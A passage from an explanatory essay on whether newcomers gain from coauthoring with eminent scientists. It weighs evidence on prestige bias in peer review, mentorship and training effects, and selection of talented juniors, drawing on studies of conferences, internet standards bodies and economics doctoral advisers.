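However, no reviewer in the experiment saw both names, as they would on a paper a newcomer wrote with a laureate. Reviewers might treat such a paper as the laureate's, or guess that the newcomer did most of the work and discount the famous name. The 23 percent rejection rate is therefore probably the lowest a newcomer could hope for. Smith is also far better known than most of the top scientists in Li and colleagues' study.

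### Known names beside unknown ones

The conference experiment by Tomkins and colleagues comes closer to a newcomer's situation. Each of 500 papers went to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. A paper counted as having a famous author if anyone on it had at least 100 publications and had published at the conference at least three times before, so a student's paper with a famous supervisor would qualify. Of the 500 papers, 81 had a famous author.

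Tomkins and colleagues then adjusted for the opinions of reviewers who could not see the authors' names. They estimated that the odds of a favourable review from someone who could see the names were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times for one with an author from a top university and 2.10 times for one with an author from a top company. A famous author would therefore raise a 25 percent chance of a favourable review to about 35 percent.

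The estimate for famous authors is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.05 to 2.5. It may also be too high, because two anonymous reviews are a poor measure of a paper's quality. If famous authors write better papers, adjusting for those reviews will not fully remove the difference in quality, and the rest will be counted as an effect of the name. The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies. According to *The role of author identities in peer review*, other researchers have also raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

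Other experiments have not always found the same effect. Tomkins and colleagues describe one by Rebecca Blank at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly hid author names on some of 1,498 papers. Visible names helped authors at middle-ranking institutions but made no significant difference to those at the top or the bottom. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies are few, usually cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

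One of the most informative tests came about by accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. The organisation announces each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003 it received about 80 new or revised documents a week, and its clerical staff sometimes typed "et al." instead of the full list of names, mostly in the rush before meetings. The names still appeared on the front page of the proposal. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) used these omissions to compare proposals whose well-known authors were named in the announcement with proposals whose well-known authors were not.

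They counted authors as well known if they had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a position rather like that of a journal editor. Their simplest estimate, for 3,719 proposals with two to five authors, implies these chances of publication:

| | Names in the announcement | Names hidden by "et al." |
|---|---|---|
| A chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% |

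Proposals announced with "et al." did worse even when nobody well known was on them, probably because they had arrived during a rush of submissions. The effect of a name is therefore better measured by comparing how much a chair helped a proposal when the announcement email showed the chair's name and when it didn't. The advantage was 10 points with the name and 3.4 points without it, so about two-thirds of it came from showing the name. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

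All of these proposals had several authors, so the comparison tests the effect of a known name among coauthors. The effect is surprisingly large, given that anyone could find the name by opening the document. But staff hid a chair's name on only 127 proposals, and about five of those (3.9 percent) reached publication, so a handful of different decisions would have changed the result noticeably.

The name seems to have mattered because it drew attention. Proposals that showed a chair's name came up on more of the organisation's mailing lists than proposals where it was hidden. Hiding a name made no difference to proposals that working groups had already adopted. Nearly half of those were eventually published, and people were going to read them anyway.

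Names still affect a paper's citations after publication. Economics and finance papers usually list authors alphabetically, so whether a famous author comes first depends on the alphabet and not on who did the work. *On the Causal Effect of Fame on Citations* uses this to estimate that a paper by the most prolific author in economics and two research assistants would rise by an average of 30 percentile ranks in citations if the prolific author came first instead of second or third. The effect is stronger with three authors than with two, presumably because later papers shorten a list of three to the first name and "et al." Of these studies, this one is closest to the case of a newcomer with an eminent coauthor. It suggests that the newcomer's paper benefits most when the eminent name is the one readers see, although "et al." then replaces the newcomer's own name.

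### Blind review and preprints

Many conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers, but reviewers can often still find out who wrote a paper, so a famous coauthor may help even at that stage. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications, so a senior coauthor is much easier to recognise than a newcomer.

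Preprints make it even easier for reviewers to learn who wrote a paper. ICLR hides names during review but lets authors post their papers publicly beforehand. According to Zhao and colleagues, 37.8 percent of the 13,726 papers that received a decision in 2026 were already on the preprint server arXiv when reviewing began.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold, where an area chair, a senior member of the committee, makes the decision. Among papers with equal scores, those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted less often, by 3.4 percentage points when a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision and by 0.2 points when none had.

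This is what one would expect if area chairs gave known institutions the benefit of the doubt. But people who post preprints may differ in other ways, such as confidence or seniority, and the area chair may not have seen the preprint. The overall gap for 2019 to 2025 was also not statistically significant under the strictest test Ibrahim and colleagues applied. In the 2026 submissions, which they had committed in advance to analyse in the same way, the gap was 2.8 points and statistically significant under that test.

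Zhao and colleagues sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and classified each paper by its author from the highest tier. Reviewers' ratings rose by 0.072 points per tier if a preprint had appeared before review and by 0.057 if the authors had remained anonymous. From the bottom tier to the top, the difference adds up to about 0.14 points, and each reviewer scores in steps of two. Most of the relationship between prestige and ratings therefore exists without a preprint, which suggests that it reflects better papers, or reviewers who guessed the authors by other means. Authors who posted preprints also came from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat even the small difference as an upper bound on the effect of names.

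The difference was largest near the borderline, so it could still decide whether some papers were accepted. But it was tiny compared with the effect of Vernon Smith's name. An institution's name has less influence than a laureate's, and many ICLR reviewers never see the preprint.

Researchers who studied hiding authors' names at a computer science conference reported in Information Matters (2022) that it reduced prestige bias less than one would hope. Reviewers also disagreed with one another more when they couldn't see the names, as one would expect if they had previously relied on the same names.

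AI systems now write some reviews, and authors' names might influence them too. Zhao and colleagues asked five models to rate the same 600 papers and varied only a short description of the author. Four models rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description was of a famous senior researcher rather than someone little known. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that two other models gave almost identical scores whether the authors were prestigious, obscure or anonymous. One averaged 7.44, 7.38 and 7.43. Whether a senior coauthor's name helps a newcomer in an AI review probably depends on the model.

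### When trusting a name is reasonable

One objection to the credibility explanation is that a name carries real information. Suppose that a reviewer's score is a paper's true quality plus random error. The correlation between two reviewers' scores then equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, which would be 0.38 at the conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied. A reviewer who wants the best estimate of a paper's quality should therefore give their own reading only 38 percent of the weight and give the rest to the average for papers of that kind:

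estimate = 0.38 × own reading + 0.62 × group average

If papers with a famous author are on average half a standard deviation better than others, then a reviewer who finds two papers equally impressive should rate the one with the famous author 0.31 standard deviations higher (0.62 × 0.5). This makes the reviewer more accurate on average, but it is unfair to an unknown author whose paper is just as good.

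The evidence from the internet standards body partly fits this reasoning. When Simcoe and Waguespack included both the authors' past publications and their positions as chairs in their analysis, hiding the publication record still mattered, but hiding the position did not. Readers may therefore have been responding more to a track record than to rank.

They also tested whether well-known authors were held to a lower standard. If so, weaker proposals from chairs would be published and later cited less. But other standards documents cited the chairs' proposals more, patents cited them about equally, and the results for academic journals were unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test and found that accepted borderline papers from less prestigious institutions went on to receive fewer citations than those from top institutions with the same scores. If area chairs had held the papers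 from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, those papers should have received more citations.

Neither result rules out favouritism, because fame itself attracts citations. An undeserving paper with a famous author might be cited often enough to look deserving. The same problem applies to Sekara and colleagues' finding that new last authors in *Nature* received fewer citations.

For the newcomer, though, it makes little difference whether the reviewer's trust is reasonable, because the same manuscript still does better with a known name on it. The objection does change how credibility relates to selection. If senior researchers are good at choosing newcomers, readers can correctly infer something about the newcomer from a senior coauthor's name. Some of the credibility would then be the newcomer's own, gained earlier than it would have been without the collaboration.

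### From one paper to twenty years

A more serious objection is that a good reception for one paper doesn't explain why someone is ahead twenty years later. Li and colleagues found almost the same gap in citations after they excluded the papers from the first three years. A sudden gain in status also seems to have little lasting effect. Pierre Azoulay of MIT and his coauthors studied biomedical scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment. Citations to the papers they had already published rose only slightly and for a short time.

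Defenders of the credibility explanation reply that the help comes repeatedly. Suppose a newcomer submits one paper a year for twenty years, and each paper has a 25 percent chance of acceptance alone and a 35 percent chance with a known coauthor, as in the earlier example. On average, the newcomer would have five papers accepted working alone and seven with a known coauthor on every paper.

| Papers with a known coauthor | Expected acceptances in 20 years | Advantage over none |
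|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | – |
| The first 3 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Any 10 | 6.0 | 20% |
| All 20 | 7.0 | 40% |

Having a well-known coauthor on only their first three papers helps newcomers very little over a career. Having one on half of all their papers produces a 20 percent advantage in acceptances, which is in the range of the citation gaps that Li and colleagues measured, though acceptances and citations are not the same. The credibility explanation therefore works only if newcomers keep finding well-known coauthors, as the juniors with an early top coauthor did in that study.

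Attention to one paper can also spread to an author's other papers. Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen (2025), in *The golden leap*, found that after economists first published in one of the discipline's top five journals, their earlier papers received more citations. A newcomer who publishes in such a journal with a senior coauthor might also receive more citations for earlier work that the coauthor had no part in.

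Attention may improve the work itself, too. At the internet standards body, proposals whose well-known authors were visible also tended to go through more revisions, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the mailing lists. Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that early comments help authors develop an idea, so a small difference in attention leads to a large difference in publication. Publications then help people win jobs and grants, which starts the process Merton called cumulative advantage. *The present and future of peer review* similarly argues that small biases at different stages of reviewing can add up to large disparities. On this account, a newcomer with a well-known coauthor could end up with better work as well as a better reputation.

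Azoulay's result weakens this argument less than it first appears to. The study measured citations to papers that already existed, so it left out anything the scientists gained through new papers, collaborators or funding. The boost was also larger for scientists of relatively low status and for papers of uncertain quality, and newcomers have the lowest status and the quality of their work is the most uncertain.

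The credibility of a known name is a weaker explanation for why some newcomers repeatedly get to work with top scientists. Reviewers who rely on a name do so because they know little else about the author, but a top scientist who has worked with someone for two years knows a lot about them. If that person keeps getting invitations to collaborate, it's probably because they are good at the work, whether they were good to begin with or learned it from the senior researcher. A name is more likely to determine who gets a first acceptance, a first careful reading or perhaps a first job interview, although none of these experiments studied hiring. It should matter less as the newcomer's own record grows, just as it made no difference to the internet proposals that working groups had already adopted.

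## The case that senior coauthors train the people they work with

People who favour the training explanation think newcomers who worked with top scientists still do good work decades later because they learned how to do research well, mostly by working beside someone who already knew how.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, list skills that students learn from mentors rather than textbooks, such as choosing problems, framing research questions, answering reviewers and presenting results with some style. They use Zuckerman's term "tacit information" for knowledge that is hard to write down and so passes between people informally and in person. A student who works on a paper sees the projects the group dropped, the first draft of the introduction and the letter that won over a hostile reviewer, none of which appear in the published version. Sekara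 and colleagues explain the chaperone effect in much the same way.

*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Feldon and colleagues suggesting that doctoral students' skills may depend more on the postdoctoral researchers and senior students in their laboratory than on the professor's own mentoring. If so, a top scientist's name on a paper is partly a sign of what sort of laboratory the newcomer was in.

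Some of this knowledge should apply only to one journal or field. An editor at a general journal wants to know why an outsider should care about a result, while a specialist reviewer wants to see the control experiment that the last three papers in the area included. Learning to satisfy one doesn't necessarily teach someone to satisfy the other. The high share of physicists who enter a subfield with someone already publishing in it fits this idea. Battiston and colleagues counted everyone new to the subfield, including experienced physicists who moved from another one, and those physicists would have less need for a guide if general research skill were enough. But they may join insiders for the equipment or data and learn little from them.

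Taste in problems, by contrast, should be useful anywhere. So the training explanation can predict either that newcomers do well where their senior coauthors worked or that they do well wherever they go.

### Why a joint paper is a poor sign of mentoring

To test either prediction, researchers need to know who trained whom. Author lists are a poor guide to this, and one study that relied on them was retracted.

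In November 2020 *Nature Communications* published an article on "informal mentorship" by Bedoor AlShebli, Kinga Makovi and Talal Rahwan. The preprint, *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (2019), counted a junior scientist as the protégé of a senior coauthor if they shared a discipline and a US-based affiliation, which produced 2.5 million pairs. One of its two measures of a mentor's quality was the average number of citations the mentor had received per year before the first joint paper.

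Readers immediately objected, above all to the claim that having more female mentors was associated with less impact for female protégés. Five weeks later, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2020) withdrew the article in *Retraction Note*. Three independent experts had agreed with readers that coauthorship is not a valid measure of mentorship, and noted that the article had not validated its measure of mentors' quality either. AlShebli and colleagues maintain that their findings about coauthorship are still valid.

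*Regarding mentorship* (2020), the journal's editorial on the affair, says that some of the same concerns came up in the first round of peer review, and that the authors responded by adding a survey. They wrote to 2,000 of the supposed protégés, and 167 completed it. For each of five career skills, between 72 and 85 percent of respondents agreed that they had received advice. But people who remember a helpful senior colleague are more likely to answer such a survey, and receiving some advice is much less than being trained.

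Coauthorship is an unreliable sign of mentorship. A senior author may have supplied only money, a sample or a name. The retracted article included papers with up to twenty authors, so one paper could give a junior scientist many "mentors" at once. Other mentors never appear on the paper. Garmire (2021), in *Mentorship is not co-authorship*, points out that mentors also advise on careers and help people through difficulties, neither of which requires a joint paper.

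The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' findings on top scientists. An advantage from coauthoring with a top scientist doesn't show that the scientist taught the newcomer anything. The better studies of such teaching start from records of who supervised whose doctorate.

### Advisers who had not yet won their prizes

Ma and colleagues assembled such records for 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than 1.1 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They linked mentors to protégés using a database of doctoral dissertations, and added links from two genealogy websites that track academics' advisers and students.

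Talented students seek out talented advisers, and Ma and colleagues tried to account for this by grouping advisers with similar records on eleven traits, including citations, papers, journals, coauthors, number of students and university rank. The records matched year by year from the advisers' first publications until one adviser in each group won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues then compared only the students who had graduated under that adviser before the prize with the students of the other advisers in the group.

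The timing separates skill from status. Before the prize, the future winners were no better known than the matched advisers, at least by these measures, so their reputations could not have helped students more. But the future winners must already have had the ability to do prizewinning research, and students could learn from it. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute any difference between the two groups of students to a hidden skill that the future winners passed on.

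The difference was large. "Superstars" in the table are protégés who won a prize, joined the US National Academy of Sciences and were in the top quarter of their field for citations.

| Outcome for the protégé | Ratio before controls | Ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Became a "superstar" | 5.4 | 1.5 |

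Each ratio compares the protégés of future prizewinners with those of the matched advisers. The last column gives odds ratios from a regression that also controlled for factors such as the protégé's university, number of coauthors and citations. Without these controls, students who graduated at least ten years before the adviser's prize had almost the same advantage, with ratios of 5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the academy.

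The smaller figures are the safer ones to quote, although, as in Li and colleagues' regressions, holding citations constant may make them too small.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on topics unlike their adviser's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the adviser. They see this as a sign that the skill is general. A student who had merely inherited a fashionable topic, or the adviser's standing in it, should do worse after leaving it. The finding differs from what advisers believe. In an older study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly said their most successful protégés were the ones whose careers looked like their own.

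The result on joint papers is weaker than it sounds, because successful researchers tend to write more papers, which lowers the share they wrote with an adviser. Suppose two students each write five papers with their advisers. One leaves research after ten papers, for a share of 50 percent, and the other writes a hundred, for a share of 5 percent. The second student is more likely to win a prize, but not because they avoided their adviser. The size of the relationship is also unclear. If a protégé wrote 30 percent of their papers with the adviser rather than 10 percent, their odds of a prize would be about 26 percent lower according to the article's text and 43 percent lower according to its regression table.

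### Hidden skill or better students

Ma and colleagues matched the advisers but not the students. They assume that advisers with equal records attract equally able students, and they check this in several ways. In each group of students, about 5 percent got first jobs at universities in the top tier, 65 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. The two groups later advised similar numbers of students themselves. For a sample of students, data from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, showed no significant difference in IQ.

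These checks are fairly coarse. With only three tiers, universities in the same tier can differ a great deal, and IQ is only a rough measure of the ability to find a good problem. The most telling result is that the future prizewinners' protégés did worse than the comparison group for about the first ten years after graduation, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, and then overtook it. If future prizewinners had just taken the students with the most obvious promise, those students should have been ahead from the beginning.

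That leaves students whose promise was not obvious. An adviser's skill may be missing from a database but visible to a 22-year-old who visits the laboratory and talks to the people in it, and the students who recognise it may already have good taste. They might also choose slow, ambitious projects, which would explain the poor start as well as training does. Or the adviser could be the one who spots promise, since someone who is good at picking problems may also be good at picking people.

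The students could even be the reason for the adviser's prize. Suppose two chemists have identical records in 1980 and each takes on a student. One student happens to be brilliant, graduates in 1985 and is behind the work that wins the adviser a prize in 1995. Ma and colleagues' method would make it look as though the adviser had a hidden skill and the student learned it. Important work usually gets cited, so matching on citations up to the year of the prize would catch some of these cases, but not all.

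The timing doesn't rule out borrowed credibility altogether either. It only establishes when the student graduated, and the student's own prize may come much later. The chemist's student might win one in 2005, ten years after the adviser became famous and perhaps with the adviser's nomination. The protégés pulled ahead only about ten years after graduation, which is also consistent with borrowed credibility. There is another hint of it in the regression, where having an adviser who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences roughly doubled a protégé's odds of election to the academy, while having a future prizewinner as an adviser multiplied them by 1.4. The academy's members elect its new members, so connections may well matter in those elections.

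None of these alternatives is obviously right, and some require a lot of coincidence across thousands of students. The study is the best evidence that eminent scientists pass on a skill, but "skill not visible in the record" could be a student's own talent or something a teacher passed on. Ma and colleagues say that random assignment would settle the question, but rule it out because it could harm students' careers.

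Studies of later training also have difficulty separating training from selection. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than doctoral advisers did. Perhaps people learn most just before becoming independent. But postdoctoral mentors also choose from people who have finished a doctorate, so they have far more evidence of who is good.

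### Students who got more of the adviser's time

If senior people train newcomers, it should matter how much time they have for each one. An adviser's fame usually grows over a career, while the time available for each student shrinks. Borrowed credibility should therefore favour students who arrive late, as should selection if famous advisers can choose from more applicants, whereas training could favour students who arrive early.

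Mathematics is a good field for studying the effect of training because, according to Northwestern University, mathematicians do not normally sign their students' papers, so a student's record isn't full of joint work with the adviser. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by the number of students each person later trained, which was higher for members of the National Academy of Sciences and rose with the number of publications. For comparison, they generated random genealogies that kept everyone's graduation year and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom.

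When an adviser trained at least ten students over a career, protégés from the first third of that career went on to train 29 percent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Protégés of advisers who had only one or two students trained 37 percent more than expected.

Fame does not easily explain this. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy advisers devote less to each student as their careers go on, and that advisers with few students know how much effort each one takes. In Akst's *New scientists, better mentors?*, Amaral adds that older advisers may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. But Malmgren and colleagues do not rule out selection, since students who hope to have many students of their own may seek out a prolific adviser early in that adviser's career. It is also possible that advisers whose first students do well attract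 more, and so are more likely to end up with ten. That would account for the 29 percent surplus among early protégés, but not for the later deficit.

Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, analysed 250,838 adviser-student pairs at 312 American universities, with doctorates awarded from 2006 to 2019. Students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more, both during the doctorate and in the five years after it. Their odds of getting a faculty job at an American institution within five years were 16 percent higher than for students of mid-career advisers and 27.5 percent higher than for students of late-career advisers.

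The advisers' own publication records explained only some of this. When Hong and colleagues held those records constant, the gap in citations shrank and the gap in productivity grew. They suspect that younger advisers' closer attention explains part of the rest. Younger advisers are also under pressure to publish before a tenure decision, so their students will probably write more papers, whether or not the students learn more.

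Students of late-career advisers had 14 to 24 percent higher odds of later writing with one of the adviser's collaborators, without the adviser, in engineering, mathematics and computing, the natural sciences and the social sciences. In medicine and health, their odds were lower. Among students who got faculty jobs, those with mid- or late-career advisers were also more likely to be hired by some of the higher-ranked universities, though only in certain fields. So the most established advisers, who most resemble the top scientists in Li and colleagues' study, seem better at providing contacts than at raising a student's output.

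Having more than one adviser may also help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found this for over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, again measuring success by the number of students each scientist went on to train. Scientists whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely to train either many students or none.

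### Large groups and the people who leave them

Students also compete with one another for an adviser's time. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied chemists, neuroscientists and physicists using genealogical records of 309,654 scientists. They defined a student's group as everyone the same mentor trained in the five years before and after the student graduated. Large groups were those in the top quarter by size for that year, and small groups those in the bottom quarter. They counted students as having "survived" in academia if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

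In the 1990s, the survival rate in academia was 30 to 40 percent lower for students from large groups than for those from small ones. According to Physics World, the rate in physics in 1990 was 33 percent for students from large groups and 61 percent for those from small ones. Students with more productive mentors also survived less often. But among the survivors, those from large groups received more citations per year and trained more students.

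The two findings are compatible. If 100 physicists started in each kind of group, then at the 1990 survival rates 33 from large groups and 61 from small groups would stay in academia. If those from large groups trained eight students each and those from small groups six, they would train 264 and 366 students in all, respectively. Large groups would look better in a study of only the people who stayed, but worse in one that followed everyone who started. Xing and colleagues criticize earlier research on mentors because most of it looked at people who had remained in academia.

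The success of the survivors is therefore poor evidence of training. If a large group lost all but its strongest third, that third would look impressive even if nobody had learned anything there. The lower survival rate is better evidence, because it suggests that getting less of a mentor's time does harm. In the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, attributes the lower rate to competition for that time. By then the team had extended the analysis to over 1.5 million researchers and again found lower survival in large groups and greater success among the survivors.

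Survival here only means staying in academia, though, so a physicist who leaves a large group for a well-paid job in industry counts as a dropout. The records may also exaggerate the gap. They come from a website that volunteers fill in, and volunteers may list every student of a famous mentor but only the successful students of an obscure one. That would make the obscure mentor's group look smaller, and better at keeping people in academia, than it really was. Xing and colleagues got similar results when they counted people as survivors if they were still publishing ten years after graduation, but that would not correct for missing students.

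### Elite journals during and after training

Zeng and colleagues return to joint papers, with better information about who the mentor was. They took 239,931 pairs of bioscience mentors and trainees who had published together, and tracked the trainees' papers in 6,847 highly cited journals. They extended the training period to three years after graduation to allow for slow publication.

Trainees who published in elite journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor than similar trainees who had not, by nearly half a standard deviation. After training, the relationship turned slightly negative. Trainees whose share of papers written with the mentor was 10 percentage points higher were 0.11 percentage points less likely to publish in an elite journal in the next five years, and those who did published 4 percent fewer such papers per year.

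If trainees learn how elite journals work by writing for them with a mentor, those who did the most of it should be ahead afterwards. Instead, the share of papers trainees wrote with their mentors is negatively related to their later success. The relationship is too small to show that close collaboration harms anyone, and Zeng and colleagues warn against concluding that trainees should collaborate less. The share also measures concentration more than teaching, since a trainee whose only paper was written with the mentor scores 100 percent.

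Trainees who published in elite journals at high rates mostly continued to do so after training, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the two rates. About 13 percent had no elite paper during training but published one later, while 27 percent published in elite journals during training and did not increase that rate afterward. Zeng and colleagues say that selection, cumulative advantage or something learned in training could each produce this persistence, and that their design cannot distinguish among them.

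They also found that trainees who kept more of their old topics in the first three years after training published more in elite journals in years 4 to 10, which seems to conflict with the advice to leave the adviser's topic. Over longer periods, keeping old topics went with publishing less. Both results could be right if new researchers do best by starting from what they know and moving on later. The prizes that Ma and colleagues studied reward whole careers. Keeping coauthors from the joint papers was more consistently helpful. Each additional tenth of them that a trainee kept in those first three years went with about 5 percent more elite papers in years 4 to 10. Some of that may be skill, but some of it comes from knowing the right people.

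## The case that top scientists pick people who would succeed anyway

Leading researchers can choose whom they work with. MIT's economics department admitted 38 of 794 applicants to its doctoral programme in 2014 and 27 of 895 in 2024, according to Angrist and Diederichs (2024), in *Dissertation Paths*. Before inviting a student to write a paper, a professor there has usually read the student's references and early drafts, talked with them for months, and perhaps looked through their code, none of which is recorded in a publication database.

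People who favour the selection explanation think these private judgements account for most of the gap between careers over the following twenty years. They can still accept that a famous name helps a paper, since the experiments that put different names on the same manuscript rule out selection as the cause. Li and colleagues concede that their matching can't rule out selection as the cause of the later gap, because a top scientist had chosen one junior in each pair and had perhaps turned down the other.

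### A large gap with no effect behind it

An invented example shows how much selection could explain. Suppose 1,000 juniors have identical publication records after three years, but 200 are strong and 800 are ordinary, a difference that a professor might notice in conversation. Strong juniors have a 50 percent chance of writing with a top scientist, and ordinary ones have a 20 percent chance. The collaboration has no effect on their careers, so after twenty years 55 percent of the strong juniors and 10 percent of the ordinary ones have become top scientists, whoever their early coauthors were.

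| | Early top coauthor | No early top coauthor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong juniors | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary juniors | 160 | 640 |
| Strong juniors who become top scientists | 55 | 55 |
| Ordinary juniors who become top scientists | 16 | 64 |
| Share who become top scientists | 71 of 260 (27.3%) | 119 of 740 (16.1%) |

The gap is about 11 points, almost the same as the one Li and colleagues found among juniors outside every top tenth (27.2 percent against 15.7). Other invented numbers would give a larger or smaller gap, so the similarity is not evidence that selection is the cause. But the gap appears even though the top scientists in the example are not especially good judges. Most of the juniors they write with are ordinary, and they miss half of the strong ones.

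The real success rates differ by a factor of 1.7. If selection alone explains the gap, ordinary juniors succeed equally often in both groups, so strong juniors must be at least 1.7 times as common among those with a top coauthor, however talented they are. In the example, they are nearly three times as common, making up 38 percent of juniors with a top coauthor and 14 percent of the rest. Whether real top scientists sort juniors that sharply depends on how much a three-year record fails to show about them. A record of about three papers and four citations probably fails to show a lot.

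### Economists and their advisers

Angrist and Diederichs tested for this kind of sorting among economics PhD graduates of Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They linked about 8,000 dissertations to their advisers and to the graduates' later papers. Most of the analysis covers 5,676 people who graduated between 1994 and 2017, and counts their papers in about 137 highly cited journals during the six years after graduation. Graduates averaged 1.56 such papers, and about half had none.

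The busiest tenth of professors account for roughly half of the advising relationships in the data, while the less busy half advised fewer than a tenth of the graduates. A student usually has about three advisers, so Angrist and Diederichs averaged the advisers' records for each student.

Students with at least one adviser in the top tenth for recent publications wrote 0.70 more papers than other graduates of the same school and year, and those with an adviser in the top tenth for number of students wrote 0.47 more. How well an adviser's earlier students had done was the best predictor among the advisers' traits. When Angrist and Diederichs considered all three traits together, the number of students mattered only for the busiest advisers.

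Students who had published anything by the time they graduated went on to write about 1.7 more papers than those who had not, but having an adviser as a coauthor made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that a senior coauthor's name launches careers, and fits the idea that some people are good at research early.

The result is less certain than it sounds, because only 193 students had published with an adviser. The estimated difference is −0.15 papers, with a 95 percent margin of about half a paper either way. For papers in the six leading economics journals, the estimate is 0.22 more for students who had written with an adviser, which is large compared with an average of 0.39 but could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone in the study also had access to eminent professors, so it doesn't compare students with and without a famous supporter.

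An older study of economists reached the opposite conclusion. Hilmer and Hilmer examined 1,888 people who earned doctorates from the top 30 programmes in the early 1990s, and found that those who had written with their advisers were more likely to publish. Their controls include the quality of the programme and adviser, the type of first job and several other traits, but not whether the student had published early. If most of the difference comes from being an early publisher, as Angrist and Diederichs' results suggest, students who wrote with advisers would look better in the older study even if the advisers had added nothing.

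### Comparing departments instead of students

The links between advisers' records and students' success could still reflect sorting, so Angrist and Diederichs also compared whole departments over time.

In a hypothetical department, ten students graduate each year. The five strong students will publish three papers each and the other five will publish one each, no matter who advises them. All the strong students choose the same famous adviser. That adviser's students average three papers and everyone else's average one, so someone comparing the two groups would credit the adviser with two extra papers per student.

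Now the adviser moves to another university. The strong students choose someone else and still publish three papers each. The department's average stays at two papers per student, which correctly implies that the adviser had no effect. If the adviser had added a paper for each of their students, the average would have fallen from 2.5 to 2. The average includes every student in the department, whoever their adviser is, so sorting among its advisers cannot distort it.

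Real departments differ in other ways, and publishing changes over time, so Angrist and Diederichs subtracted each school's usual level of output and each graduating year's general level. This let them test whether, for example, Princeton's graduates did unusually well in years when Princeton's advisers were unusually productive. They used two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts the traits of each student's advisers from the school and period in which the student graduated, without using the student's own choice of adviser. The second stage relates the student's publications to that prediction.

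Comparing groups of graduates is less precise than comparing the 5,676 students individually. Angrist and Diederichs grouped graduating years in threes, which gives eight periods at eight schools, or 64 groups. Once they allow for differences between schools and between periods, only 49 independent comparisons remain. Using single years would create more groups, but a small department may have only twenty graduates a year. An average of so few people depends heavily on which students happened to be there, and this pulls the estimate back towards the one from comparing students.

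The table gives the estimated number of extra papers a graduate writes in the six years after the doctorate, with 95 percent margins calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adviser trait | Comparing students | Comparing schools over time |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' own recent papers (one more on average) | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |
| Papers by advisers' past students (one more on average) | 0.28 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.39 |
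| Advisers' recent students (one more on average) | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Wrote a paper with an adviser before graduating | −0.15 ± 0.47 | −0.23 ± 4.0 |

In the school-level test, the estimate for past students' success drops from 0.28 to 0.05, roughly what we would expect if advisers whose students did well attract promising new students without improving them. Angrist and Diederichs suggest that this is what happens, but the margin of error around 0.05 is wide enough to include 0.28. The test removes much of the evidence that these advisers help their students, but it doesn't show that they don't. It is too imprecise to be useful on coauthoring, where the margin of error is four papers either way, more than twice what the average graduate publishes.

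The estimate for advisers' own research is the exception. It is larger in the comparison of schools, and Angrist and Diederichs consider it their strongest evidence of a real effect. Students may learn more from professors who publish a lot. However, comparing departments removes only the sorting within them. If a department that hires productive professors also starts to attract better applicants, its graduates will improve even if the new professors teach them nothing.

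Angrist and Diederichs also followed 388 advisers whose past students had been exceptionally successful and who changed universities. Departments that gained such an adviser showed little sign of producing more successful graduates afterwards. The effect of a single arrival would be hard to detect, though. If a new adviser added half a paper each to the records of five students in a department with 25 graduates a year, the department's average would rise by 0.1 papers. Chance differences between one group of 25 graduates and the next are typically more than four times that size. Pooling hundreds of moves reduces this noise, but the study could still miss a small benefit to a few students.

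### How well can anyone choose?

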